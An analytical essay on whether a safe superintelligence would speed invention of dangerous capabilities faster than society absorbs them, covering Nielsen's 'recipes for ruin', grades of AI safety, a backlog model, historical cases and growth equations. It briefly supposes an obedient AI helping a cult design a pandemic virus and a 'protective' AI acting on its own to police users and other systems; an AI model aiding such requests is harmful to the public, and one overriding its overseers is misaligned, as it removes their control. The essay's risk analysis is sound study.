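# Would a Safe Superintelligence Speed Up an Already Overheated Innovation Process?

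## The thought experiment and its five premises

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including scientific research. Most writing about the dangers of such a system concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend rather than aims of its own. A superintelligence with its own aims might push people aside or kill them. A less familiar worry is that a superintelligence could be dangerous even if alignment succeeds. The system would do what people ask, people would ask it for discoveries, and science and technology would speed up. Some of the discoveries would be new means of mass destruction or would make old ones cheaper, so it is an open question whether the world would become safer overall.

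Many people who expect superintelligence consider the question settled. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe this view as all or nothing: if alignment fails, humanity loses control for good, and if it succeeds, people use the aligned system to solve every other problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this view, granting that an aligned superintelligence could solve some of the other problems but arguing that some will arrive before it does. They add that some remedies, such as reforming slow institutions or agreeing to share power, only work if people start on them early.

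### A machine that does as people ask

In the thought experiment, the superintelligence has no hidden plan. A drug company asks it for a better gene therapy, an energy firm for a cheaper reactor, and a ministry of defence for military technology. Each gets an answer that no human team could have produced.

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute who has worked on quantum computing and written a book on neural networks, gives an even simpler version of the thought experiment in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). He asks readers to forget about AI and imagine an all-knowing oracle. Someone asks it for a simple recipe that a bright teenager could follow, with $10,000 and a month's work, to build a device that destroys the world. The oracle has no aims, so it cannot be misaligned, but if such a recipe exists, the person who asked now has it. Nielsen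 calls these "recipes for ruin". He separates the question of whether physics and present technology allow one from the question of whether a superintelligence, which would still fall far short of omniscience, could find it.

A recipe for ruin is an extreme case of a dangerous capability, which is knowledge or technology that lets someone cause harm on a very large scale. Nuclear weapons are the standard example, and many people now consider engineered pandemics the most imminent one.

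Dangerous capabilities are hard to avoid because so much knowledge is dual use, meaning it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Quantum mechanics helped produce semiconductors, much of molecular biology and the atomic bomb. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of gene therapists, who treat patients with modified viruses. To do this well, they have to learn how a virus evades the immune system, how fast it spreads and what makes its side effects lethal. Someone who can reduce these properties can very often increase them too.

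An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a billion people would probably not qualify unless war and broken infrastructure then caused extinction or a comparable loss. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, mostly uses one word for both levels of harm because the analysis of them overlaps. That is reasonable for his purposes, but some of his claims about "existential risk" therefore concern disasters that most people would survive.

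### Three grades of safety

A safe superintelligence, in the minimal sense, is one that does not turn against people. This definition doesn't specify what it does when one person wants to harm others. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen describes technical alignment as combining two properties: the system does what the user intends, and it declines what the surrounding culture considers unsafe, even when a user asks for it. These properties conflict in a case from his 2025 essay, in which a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence to design an airborne virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola, and to help release it.

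An obedient superintelligence does what its user intends, so it helps even users who intend harm. Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) warns that an entirely obedient system could do enormous damage in the service of a Vladimir Putin or of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made and released sarin gas. If the system obeys its owner before its users, and the owner has ruled out such requests, it will refuse the cult. But the owner can lift that ban at any time and is not bound by it.

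A refusing superintelligence declines the request no matter who makes it. Refusal does nothing about the cult, and the cultist can still try another system or come back with a series of innocent-looking questions about vaccines.

A protective superintelligence declines the request and then acts to keep the world safe. It might warn the police, design a vaccine in advance, or stop other AI systems from answering the same request. Taken far enough, such protection leads to a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the top level of the world that can prevent threats to its control. MacAskill and Moorhouse list extreme concentration of power among the great dangers of the period, alongside new weapons, so asking for as much protection as possible does not settle the matter.

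Nielsen complains that people slide between these meanings. In a postscript to the 2025 essay, he describes an "AI control fallacy", which confuses having control over a superintelligence with being safe from it. He compares trying to make a powerful AI system safe to trying to make matches safe. People protect a town from fire with building codes, better materials and alarms, all of which are separate from the match. The comparison makes his case look slightly stronger than it is, because a superintelligence, unlike a match, could in principle refuse to cause harm and help protect people from it.

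### Where the worry comes from

The general fear predates the thought experiment. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote in his essay "Can We Survive Technology?" that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later supplied most of the subject's vocabulary. His 2002 paper on human extinction scenarios introduced the terms "existential risk" and, as Nielsen (2024) recounts in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, "differential technological development". The second term refers to speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, an idea that did not originate in Bostrom's paper.

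In 2019 Bostrom published the vulnerable world hypothesis, which Nielsen (2023) discusses in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is roughly that some reachable technology would by default devastate civilization unless people governed it far more tightly than they govern technology now, and it does not depend on AI. Bostrom's default is a world with weak preventive policing, weak global governance and a wide spread of human motives, including a few people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. He pictured invention as drawing balls from an urn without knowing what the next one will be.

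Nielsen's essays of 2025 and 2026 connect the hypothesis to superintelligence. The central sentence of the 2025 essay is "It is not control that fundamentally matters: it's the power conferred." He thinks the power is dangerous whether a human or a machine wields it, and he treats a rogue superintelligence as a special case of too much destructive power in one place. He also makes Bostrom's idea more extreme, as he admits in the postscript, because a recipe for ruin is cheap and easy, while Bostrom's devastating technology might be expensive and difficult to build.

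### The argument

Set out in steps, the worry has five premises.

1. Dangerous capabilities already arrive faster than society absorbs them.
2. A safe superintelligence would speed up invention.
3. Faster invention uncovers more dangerous capabilities, or the same ones sooner.
4. Defences and institutions would not speed up as much.
5. Neither the system nor its owners would hold the dangerous part back.

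Therefore the total risk of existential catastrophe need not fall when a safe superintelligence arrives, and it may rise.

Nielsen does not lay out the argument this way, and he would hesitate over the opening premise, that innovation is already overheated. In *Which Future?* he writes that without superintelligence he would have considerable faith in human ingenuity to deal with problems as they arise. In the 2024 essay he goes further, saying that if superintelligence were not on the horizon, he would probably put aside his worry about science and technology and leave it to future generations. MacAskill and Moorhouse are closer to the premise, since they think a "pacing problem" already exists, in which digital technologies develop faster than the regulation and social norms around them. Even if innovation is not yet overheated, the argument can still work, provided that superintelligence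 speeds innovation up enough to use up whatever slack society has.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that AI would bring a century of technological progress within a decade. Their estimate covers AI that can substitute for human researchers, which need not be superintelligent. Nielsen also expects a great speed-up, although he thinks new bottlenecks will appear as old ones disappear.

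The premise about discovery covers two different fears. A superintelligence might find things that humans would never have found. Or it might find in 2040 what people would otherwise have found in 2240, in which case the dangers would be the same but there would be less time to prepare for each of them. Nielsen mentions both possibilities without proving either. In the 2024 essay, he takes it as a basic premise that superintelligence would speed up the discovery of recipes for ruin, and says that defending this properly would mean conveying an entire expert culture. He suspects that physicists and chemists find the premise natural because they have a feeling for how much potential is hidden in matter, and that many economists lack this feeling. That may well explain who believes the premise, but it gives an outsider little help in deciding whether to believe it.

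The claim about defences is comparative, so it would still be true if vaccines, sensors and treaties all came much faster than they do today, as long as threats came even faster. Nielsen believes this because society often meets new threats with coordinated responses, which move only as fast as institutions do.

The three grades of safety affect the premise that nobody holds the dangerous part back. This premise is most plausible for an obedient system, since then everything depends on the owners. A refusing system weakens it, at least for requests as blunt as the cultist's. The gene therapist's request is a harder case, because the wanted and unwanted knowledge are largely the same. A protective system would weaken both this premise and the one about defences, since it would be building defences itself.

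In 2023 Nielsen listed several hopes that cover some of the same ground. People may hope that recipes for ruin do not exist, that superintelligences could not develop them, that the systems' guardrails would keep humans from learning them, or that no human who learned one would have both the will and the means to use it. Any one of these would be enough if it held completely, but he has strong doubts about all of them. The five premises are broader than his list because they also cover defence and dangers that fall well short of a cheap recipe for the end of the world.

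If all five premises are true, technology would pose more danger than it would have without the acceleration, but the premises don't establish how much more. A safe superintelligence might also remove other risks, such as a takeover by a misaligned system or a natural pandemic, and the total depends on which effect is larger. So it is fairly easy to grant that total risk need not fall, but the claim that it may rise is only a possibility until somebody estimates the size of both effects. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, expect a technology explosion to raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe significantly, and for many years, yet they say explicitly that they are not claiming that faster progress would be worse than progress at the usual rate.

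### Compared with what?

To say that risk rises or falls is to compare two worlds, and one can compare a world containing a safe superintelligence with at least four others:

- a world with no superintelligence, where people go on inventing at a human pace with more limited AI tools;
- a world with a misaligned superintelligence;
- a world that gets the same safe superintelligence, but later;
- a world in which a rival builds a superintelligence instead.

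Two people can agree on every premise and still disagree about the conclusion because they have different items from this list in mind. The same probabilities can show a gain against one baseline and a loss against another.

The argument is strongest when the alternative is a world with no superintelligence. That world has no risk of a superintelligence taking over, so alignment removes no such risk, and any danger from the acceleration is added danger. That world also need not stagnate, since biomedical research would continue and narrowly focused AI could help it, as *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* notes on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would, however, have to face nuclear weapons and engineered diseases without superhuman help.

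The argument has almost no force when a safe superintelligence is compared with a misaligned one. The same web page assumes that a misaligned system would kill everyone, including the sick people it might have cured. If so, a safe system could hardly do worse, whatever it discovered. Much of the common feeling that solving alignment must make the world safer comes from this comparison, where it is justified.

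Comparing a safe superintelligence now with a safe one later isolates the question of pace, because both worlds get the discoveries. The later world has had more time to build defences and repair institutions, which matters a lot if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that some preparations only work in advance. But during that time people have kept dying of diseases the system might have cured, and each extra year has been another chance for existing dangers to cause disaster.

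A developer in a race will compare its own system with a rival's. The rival's might obey someone worse, refuse no requests, or be misaligned, so building a safe one first seems responsible. Nielsen's 2023 notes contain a case that complicates this argument. In it, one company builds the first superintelligence, which is perfectly safe, and other people then use the company's ideas to build less safe systems, some because they define safety differently and some because they are incompetent. If Nielsen is right, the rival's system gets built whether or not the safe one comes first, and the safe one may even make it arrive sooner. Whether going first is worthwhile then depends on how much protection the safe system can put in place before the others catch up, and on whether its owners ask it to.

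## What an overheated innovation process is

Innovation is overheated when dangerous capabilities arrive faster than society absorbs them. The argument's opening premise is that this is already happening. To absorb a capability, people have to detect the danger and then contain it through law, a defence or both. Let *a* be the number of dangerous capabilities that arrive in a decade, and *b* the number that society absorbs in the same time. The backlog of unabsorbed capabilities then grows by *a* − *b* per decade.

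### The backlog in numbers

Suppose that ten dangerous capabilities arrive per decade and society absorbs nine. The backlog grows by one per decade, which a society might live with for a long time. Then some new source of invention triples the arrivals to 30. The same source helps the defenders too, and absorption rises by half, to 13.5. Now the backlog grows by 16.5 per decade. The defenders are doing better than ever, and they are falling behind more than sixteen times as fast. (All these figures are invented.)

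The backlog also determines how long each danger goes unaddressed. If society deals with capabilities in order of arrival, a new one has to wait for all the earlier ones. Suppose both worlds start with no backlog. After ten years, the slower world has one capability waiting and clears nine per decade, so a new capability waits about 13 months. The faster world has 16.5 waiting and clears 13.5 per decade, so the wait is about 12 years. After twenty years, the wait in the faster world is more than 24 years.

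To stop the backlog growing in the faster world, absorption would have to more than triple, from 9 to 30. If it only tripled, the backlog would grow by three per decade instead of one, although the wait after the first decade would still be 13 months.

The same speed-up can overheat a process that still has spare capacity. If eight capabilities arrive per decade and society can absorb nine, there is no backlog. If arrivals then triple to 24 and capacity rises by half to 13.5, as before, the backlog grows by 10.5 capabilities per decade.

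The model leaves a lot out. It counts all capabilities equally, though a cheap recipe for a pandemic matters far more than a slightly better explosive, so a serious version would need to weight them. It treats the two rates as independent, though a dual-use discovery can raise both. It also ignores how the backlog affects absorption. An overworked agency gives each case less attention, while a disaster may suddenly bring new money and laws.

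A backlog can also be large without growing. Nielsen considers nuclear weapons an ongoing threat that people have only partly dealt with, 81 years after Hiroshima. If no further dangerous capability arrived, innovation would no longer be overheated, but the warheads would still exist.

### Where the word comes from

Economists use "overheated" more precisely. Jahan and Mahmud, in *The Output Gap*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, define an economy's potential output as what it can produce at full capacity when it is most efficient. In a boom, demand can push actual output above that level, with factories and workers running beyond their most efficient pace. Economists then often call the economy overheated. Prices start to rise, and the central bank may raise interest rates to cool the economy.

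Society's capacity to absorb dangers is the counterpart of potential output, and it is equally hard to observe. Jahan and Mahmud point out that economists can only estimate potential output, and that the estimate is least certain for the recent past, the period policymakers care about most. But an economist who has misjudged potential output will sooner or later see inflation. Overheated innovation has no such warning sign, because a backlog of dangerous capabilities may do no visible harm for decades and then do a great deal at once.

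There is also no equivalent of a central bank to slow invention down. In *Overheating* (2018), the anthropologist Thomas Hylland Eriksen makes this complaint about globalisation in general. He uses "overheating" to mean accelerating change without a thermostat, where nobody has the authority to say that enough is enough. His account covers trade, tourism, migration, cities and above all population and energy use, so it is much broader than an overheated innovation process.

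The chemist Thomas Vogt (2016), in *How fast should we innovate?*, asks whether there is such a thing as an "overheated innovation environment", but he doesn't define the phrase. He worries about scarce materials. He cites a study of 62 technologically important metals, none of which has a substitute in all its major uses, and he wants governments to slow products that depend on scarce elements while speeding up the search for replacements. He leaves software out, but his suggestion that each innovation may have its own best speed still applies to it. If so, cooling an overheated process need not mean slowing everything.

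*Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) comes closer to the meaning used here, though it doesn't use the word "overheated". It describes "limits to assimilable innovation" and includes untested chemicals and new technologies usable for mass destruction under that heading. It says that technology can change rapidly while political and social institutions generally change very slowly. This claim about *a* and *b* is plausible, but the paper gives no figures for either.

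The idea is at least as old as von Neumann's 1955 essay. In a passage Nielsen quotes, von Neumann blamed the crisis on the speed of progress and wrote that "further acceleration can no longer be absorbed as in the past". He argued that earlier societies had absorbed it by spreading their activities over a larger area, which no longer worked because the effects of technology now reached the whole earth. He thought there was still hope, because humanity had been through similar tests and seemed to have an inborn ability to come through them after some trouble.

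### Fast is not the same as overheated

Some very fast changes hardly strain society's defences. Eriksen reports that people took 0.35 trillion photographs in 2010 and a trillion in 2015. This may have altered how people see pictures, but it gave few of them the means to kill on a large scale. A slow process can also be overheated, even if it produces only one dangerous capability per century, if society never manages to absorb any of them.

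A delay between invention and regulation doesn't prove overheating either. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* notes that rules normally trail innovation, and that part of the lag is deliberate because regulators want to understand a technology before regulating it. Making rules too early can also do harm. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which enthusiasm for a new technology gives way to panic and then to legal suppression. It warns that such laws can push innovation out of contested fields into less regulated ones, whether or not those are more fruitful.

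If that is right, counting laws is a poor way to estimate *b*. A law against a harmless technology absorbs nothing, and it may even raise *a* if it drives inventors to a field that nobody is watching.

There is also evidence that research is slowing down. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured research productivity as the growth that research produces divided by the number of researchers, adjusted for what researchers cost. For the American economy as a whole, this measure had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. In the paper's best-known case, the chip industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace.

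Citations provide a second line of evidence. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) examined 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They called a work disruptive if later works cited it without also citing the sources it built on, as if it had made those sources obsolete. Average disruptiveness fell steeply in every broad field over the decades they studied.

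Critics dispute how much of that fall is real. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) pointed out that a work with no recorded references gets the highest possible disruptiveness score. Such entries are more common among older works, often because the database is missing their reference lists. When Holst and colleagues removed them, most of the decline disappeared. Park and colleagues have since replied that the decline remains after correcting for these entries, so the question is open. The productivity findings don't depend on citations and are more secure, although they measure economic growth and technical performance rather than ideas themselves.

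Even if both findings are correct, they don't show that innovation has cooled, because they measure output per unit of effort or per paper, and the backlog depends on total output. In the chip industry, each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much as before, but there were eighteen times as many researchers, so chips kept improving at the same rate. Park and colleagues likewise found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant while average disruptiveness fell.

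Even if total research output fell, the innovation process could still be overheated. The dangerous share of research could grow, or the institutions that absorb its results could slow down more than the laboratories. An old capability may also become dangerous again by getting cheaper, without any disruptive idea. According to Nielsen, the great powers in 1900 could cause enormous destruction but not extinction. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten humanity's existence, at the cost of a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. By 2026, he says, bioengineering has put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost. Part of that last step is the spread of known techniques, which would barely show up in a study of research productivity.

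The fall in research productivity weakens the premise that innovation is already overheated only if overheating means rapid progress per researcher. Whether AI will reverse that fall is a separate question about *a*.

### Three late responses

In some well-documented cases, the response came late. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used as refrigerants and spray propellants, turned out to damage the ozone layer. Refiners added lead to petrol to stop engines knocking, and builders used asbestos as insulation and fireproofing.

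| | Commercial use | Early warning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1930s | 1974 | 1989: Montreal Protocol enters into force |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1924–25 | 1970s: United States begins to phase it out; 2021: last country stops selling it for cars |
| Asbestos | late 19th century | 1898 | 1931: British rules on factory dust; 1999: full British ban |

The delays have different causes. With CFCs, noticing the problem took most of the time. CFCs had been in commercial production for around 40 years before the chemists Mario Molina and Frank Rowland showed that ultraviolet light in the upper atmosphere could break them down and release chlorine that destroys ozone (Kunnas, 2022, *Comment on "Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities"*). Until then, people considered them mostly harmless because they were neither toxic nor flammable. Kunnas concludes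 that ordinary screening for toxicity and persistence cannot rule out such surprises. After the warning, the treaty took 15 years, which is quick for a global agreement.

The risk of leaded petrol, by contrast, was clear early. Lead was a known poison, workers at the plants that made the additive died in 1924, and public health experts warned of the danger at a national conference the next year. Cars burned leaded petrol for another half century before the American phase-out began. Better detection would have helped little, because there was no will to act against an industry with a useful product. Asbestos combined a lack of will with harm that was hard to detect early. A British factory inspector described the harm from its dust in 1898, but the cancers it causes typically appear decades after exposure, so each new use could spread for a long time before its victims fell ill.

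So *b* is a chain of at least two steps, detection and control, and either can slow the whole process. Faster laboratory research might have shortened the forty years before the CFC warning, but it would have done much less to shorten the fifty years of leaded petrol.

The three cases support the opening premise less strongly than they first appear to. People remember them because things went wrong, and three cases picked for their late responses can't establish that technologies generally arrive faster than society absorbs them. Commercial aviation would give the opposite impression, since Nielsen reports that deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years. He also ranks CFCs low on the scale of dangers, as serious but not a threat to civilization. The cases do show that society can take decades to deal with even a plain physical harm from products that nobody meant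 as weapons and no enemy was working to spread.

### Restraint before the fact

People responded to mirror life before the technology existed. Many of the molecules of life come in a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and living things use only one form of each. Their proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA is right-handed. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which interest drug developers because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be a whole organism made of mirror-image molecules.

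In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a paper in *Science* by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, warned against making a microbe from mirror-image molecules. Immune systems recognise and attack microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror microbe might evade the defences of people, animals and plants. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria might also fail to attack it. The 38 authors thought that building such an organism would take at least another decade. They recommended that nobody do so, and that funders not support the work, unless compelling evidence shows that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Kate Adamala, the first author, had been working towards a mirror cell herself and gave it up.

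As of October 2026, nobody is known to have built a mirror bacterium. Scientists detected the danger before the capability existed and took a first step towards containing it. This is evidence against any strong version of the opening premise that society always responds too late.

Several things made restraint comparatively easy, though. The organism would be hard to build, so only a few groups could try. Most of the potential medical benefits come from separate mirror molecules, which researchers can keep making without a living cell. And there was no industry to compensate. Gene therapy has none of these advantages, since its dual-use knowledge is already used to treat patients. The restraint also has to last, but a paper in *Science* isn't binding, and mirror life will become easier to build as tools improve, so a problem that people absorbed in 2024 could return to the backlog in 2040.

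### What AI developers said about pace in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, some of the people building advanced AI were saying that it was moving too fast. On September 12, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier"; the frontier is the industry's word for the most capable models. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026) reported that Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier".

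Others rejected a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry as a whole did not need one and pointed to his own company's decision to delay a model (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*).

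Of the proposals, outside evaluators would improve detection and so raise *b*, while an agreement on pace would lower *a*. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI promised to match that commitment. A company can let evaluators in on its own, but it may lose its lead if it slows down alone.

None of this measures overheating. Amodei and Altman see unreleased systems, so their alarm deserves some weight, but their companies might also gain from rules that bind their competitors. Zuckerberg and Trump have interests that favor the opposite view. All of them were talking about the pace of AI itself, which is only one source of dangerous capabilities, and none of them estimated how many such capabilities arrive or how many society can handle.

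### What one would have to count

Researchers have come closest to comparing the two rates in the field of chemical pollution. For the rate of arrivals, *Chemistry must respond to the crisis of transgression of planetary boundaries* puts the number of known chemical entities at around 200 million, growing by about 10 million a year. Chemists have made many of these only in amounts of less than a gram. More than 350,000 chemicals are registered for production and use. A researcher quoted in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Planetary Boundaries* (2022) says that chemical production has grown 50-fold since 1950 and is projected to triple again by 2050.

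The figures for absorption are less complete. In June 2023 the European Chemicals Agency had 7,358 substances registered at 1 to 100 tonnes a year, and 4,713 of them, or 64 percent, were still "not yet assigned" to a category showing whether they need further action. Persson and colleagues argued in 2022 that production and release were outpacing the world's capacity for assessment and monitoring, and that humanity had therefore left the safe zone for synthetic substances. Kunnas replied that this describes society's ability to keep up and doesn't show where the earth's own limit lies. He wants a moratorium on new chemicals until the backlog is gone. At a minimum, he wants yearly assessments to significantly exceed yearly introductions, which is the condition *b* > *a* applied to chemicals.

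Later researchers quantified the argument by setting the safe level of insufficiently tested substances at zero. In *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities*, Jahnke, Bai and colleagues (2026) consider zero unattainable and also undesirable, because societies depend on the services these substances provide. They propose tolerating a workable amount of uncertainty and tracking production, accumulation and harm separately. Similarly, an empty backlog of dangerous capabilities is an unrealistic target for any society that invents things, and how large a backlog such a society can safely carry is unknown.

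An untested chemical is rarely a means of mass destruction, so the chemical backlog can't stand in for the backlog of dangerous capabilities, but it suggests how hard those capabilities would be to count. Chemicals have registers, production volumes and agencies required to assess them, yet Jahnke and colleagues find the data incomplete, scattered across jurisdictions and often confidential. According to Kunnas, the public cannot identify a third of the registered chemicals and mixtures, because companies claim confidentiality or describe them ambiguously. Dangerous capabilities have no public register. Militaries keep some secret, and researchers who come across others have good reason not to publicize them.

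Estimating *a* would require a list of dangerous capabilities, with the date each became feasible, how many people could use it at what cost, and how much harm it could do. Even the general rate of innovation is hard to measure. The *French Roadmap for complex Systems 2008-2009* (2009) notes that testing whether innovations are arriving more often first requires a rigorous definition of an innovation and a careful choice of time intervals. Estimating *b* would require the dates when somebody recognised each danger, a law took effect and a defence came into use, and an estimate of how much of the danger remained afterwards.

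A less ambitious study could measure waiting times instead. Researchers would sample capabilities by when they became feasible, not by whether they later caused a scandal, and record how long each one took to get from feasibility to detection and from detection to control. If these times have lengthened over the decades, that would be evidence of overheating, and measuring the two stages separately would show whether detection or control is the bottleneck. The most recent capabilities would be the hardest to judge, since many would not yet have been detected or controlled.

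## How far a safe superintelligence would speed up invention

A safe superintelligence makes dangerous capabilities arrive faster only in the fields where it speeds up research. It can supply ideas directly, but it has to wait for test results, and it has to buy laboratories and materials or have them built. The second premise is therefore stronger in some fields than in others.

### From copied researchers to robot factories

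The speed-up starts with the ability to copy AI researchers. A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, but a developer with an AI system that can do a researcher's work can run another copy on any spare chips. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, roughly estimated that the chips used to train such a system could run it for about 40 million steps per second. Even if the system needs a thousand steps to match one second of human thought, that amounts to 40,000 researchers working at once, compared with the hundreds at leading laboratories at the time.

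The copies may also think faster. At a hundred times human speed, a line of reasoning that would take one person ten years would take about five weeks. Speed matters most when each step depends on the one before, because adding more copies helps little there.

AIs that do research can also improve AI itself. Davidson illustrates this with a single AI worker that writes three papers in three months and uses them to double its own efficiency, so that two copies can run on the same chips. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies need only two months and progress speeds up. If it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows down. Progress keeps speeding up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last. Davidson reported that the evidence from image-recognition software fell just on the side of speeding up, but he called the data very noisy.

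Physical work is the last part of the process to be automated. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to start by designing equipment and directing human workers, then hand the work over to robots as the robots improve. Robots should get cheaper with mass production. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent with every doubling of the total number produced. If robots follow the same pattern, increasing production from about 10,000 humanoid robots a year to a billion would cut their price by more than 97 percent. Automated factories could then build more automated factories.

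This last stage is much slower than copying software. In one of the paper's examples, a factory takes two years to build another, and three quarters of all factories are building new ones. The number of factories doubles about every two and a half years, so there are 16 times as many after a decade.

### The inputs to the estimate

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of progress in the decade after AI systems can collectively do about as much research as all human researchers. They think AI will probably reach that point by 2045. Their estimate of a century's progress depends on how fast AI research effort grows after that.

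This growth rate combines three inputs. Training compute is the computing power used to make a model, and inference compute is the computing power available to run it. Algorithmic efficiency is how much a developer can do with a given amount of computing power. The table shows how many times larger each becomes per year.

| | Trend in early 2025 | Conservative decade | Aggressive decade |
|---|---|---|---|
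| Training compute | 4.5 | no growth | 2 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Inference compute | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| AI research effort | at least 25 | 5 | 25 |
| Human researchers | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

In the conservative scenario, electricity shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and AI does not accelerate its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold each year, which multiplies it by about ten million over ten years. (One passage of the paper gives ten billion, which doesn't match the paper's table.) In the aggressive scenario, effort grows by a factor of about a hundred trillion over the same period.

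Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) find similar trends in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report published more than a year later. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and threefold from better algorithms, and round the result down to tenfold a year. They calculate that even if investment stopped growing, the cost of a given AI task would fall at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost slightly less than a thousand dollars in ten years.

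Both estimates extend trends that might not continue. Genewein and colleagues point out that growth in finite systems usually flattens into an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows where AI research would level off. More capable systems may also need more computing power for each task. The web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that larger training runs may already be bringing smaller improvements than before.

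### The idea-production equation

More research effort doesn't bring a proportional increase in technology. Economists often describe the relation with an equation:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

- *A* is the level of technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure it by total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.
- *S* is research effort, counted as the effective number of researchers.
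- *c* is a constant that converts effort into progress.
- λ (lambda) describes how much is lost when more people work at the same time, for instance because they duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1, nothing is lost.
- β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

MacAskill and Moorhouse take λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 from the study by Bloom, Jones and colleagues that found falling research productivity. If *S* grows at a steady rate, *A* eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. So if the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, technology eventually grows by 1.25 percent a year.

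Unlike a lasting increase in the growth of research effort, a single increase in effort speeds up technology only temporarily. Let λ be 0.75 and β 2.25, so that λ/β is a third, and suppose that *S* jumps tenfold once and then goes on growing by 4 percent a year. Technology's growth rises from 1.3 to 7.5 percent a year, then falls to about 3.4 percent after ten years and 2.2 percent after twenty-five, because each advance makes the next one harder. In the long run, growth returns to 1.3 percent, but technology remains 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. This puts it nearly 60 years ahead, which is how long ordinary growth would have taken to multiply researchers by ten.

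If the growth rate of *S* instead rises from 4 to 40 percent, the growth rate of technology eventually rises tenfold too, from 1.3 to 13 percent, and stays there for as long as *S* keeps growing at 40 percent.

A superintelligence running on a fixed set of chips, with no improvement in its software, would fit the single-jump case, but the jump might be enormous. If it were ten-millionfold, technology would eventually reach about 215 times the level it would otherwise have had.

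Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires technology to grow ten times as fast for ten years. Research effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/λ), or about 21.5, to reach that pace immediately, and then grow by 40 percent a year, or about 29-fold over the decade, to maintain it. Together, these increases multiply research effort about 620-fold.

If effort grows smoothly instead of jumping at the start, the requirement is higher. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate roughly one doubling a year, or a thousandfold in total, although solving the equation directly gives nearer 2,700-fold. They calculate that the conservative decade would make technology about 50 times as advanced and deliver more than 300 years of progress, while the direct solution gives about 33 times and 280 years. These differences hardly affect the argument, because ten-millionfold growth is thousands of times greater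 than every version of the requirement.

The choice of measure matters more. A century of progress here means that productivity rises to about three and a half times its starting level, as it would in a hundred years of 1.25 percent annual growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the idea by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into one decade, which leaves only about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic test. But the atomic bomb had little to do with productivity growth, and how much productivity grows in a decade doesn't reliably indicate whether new weapons will appear.

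### What more thinking cannot hurry

Suppose a research project takes ten years, seven spent thinking and three waiting for results. If the thinking becomes instantaneous, the project takes three years and runs 3.3 times as fast. If instead three years were spent thinking and seven waiting, the project would still take seven years and run only 1.4 times as fast, however intelligent the system is.

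Researchers sometimes have to wait for the results of one experiment before they can plan the next. A medical trial that has to follow patients for five years can't finish sooner. Other projects wait for laboratory equipment, pilot plants or rare materials, or for the money to buy them.

Regulation also adds delays. After Pfizer announced the final trial results for its COVID vaccine, almost a month passed before a key American advisory meeting on emergency authorisation. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, one possible reason is a rule that requires 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

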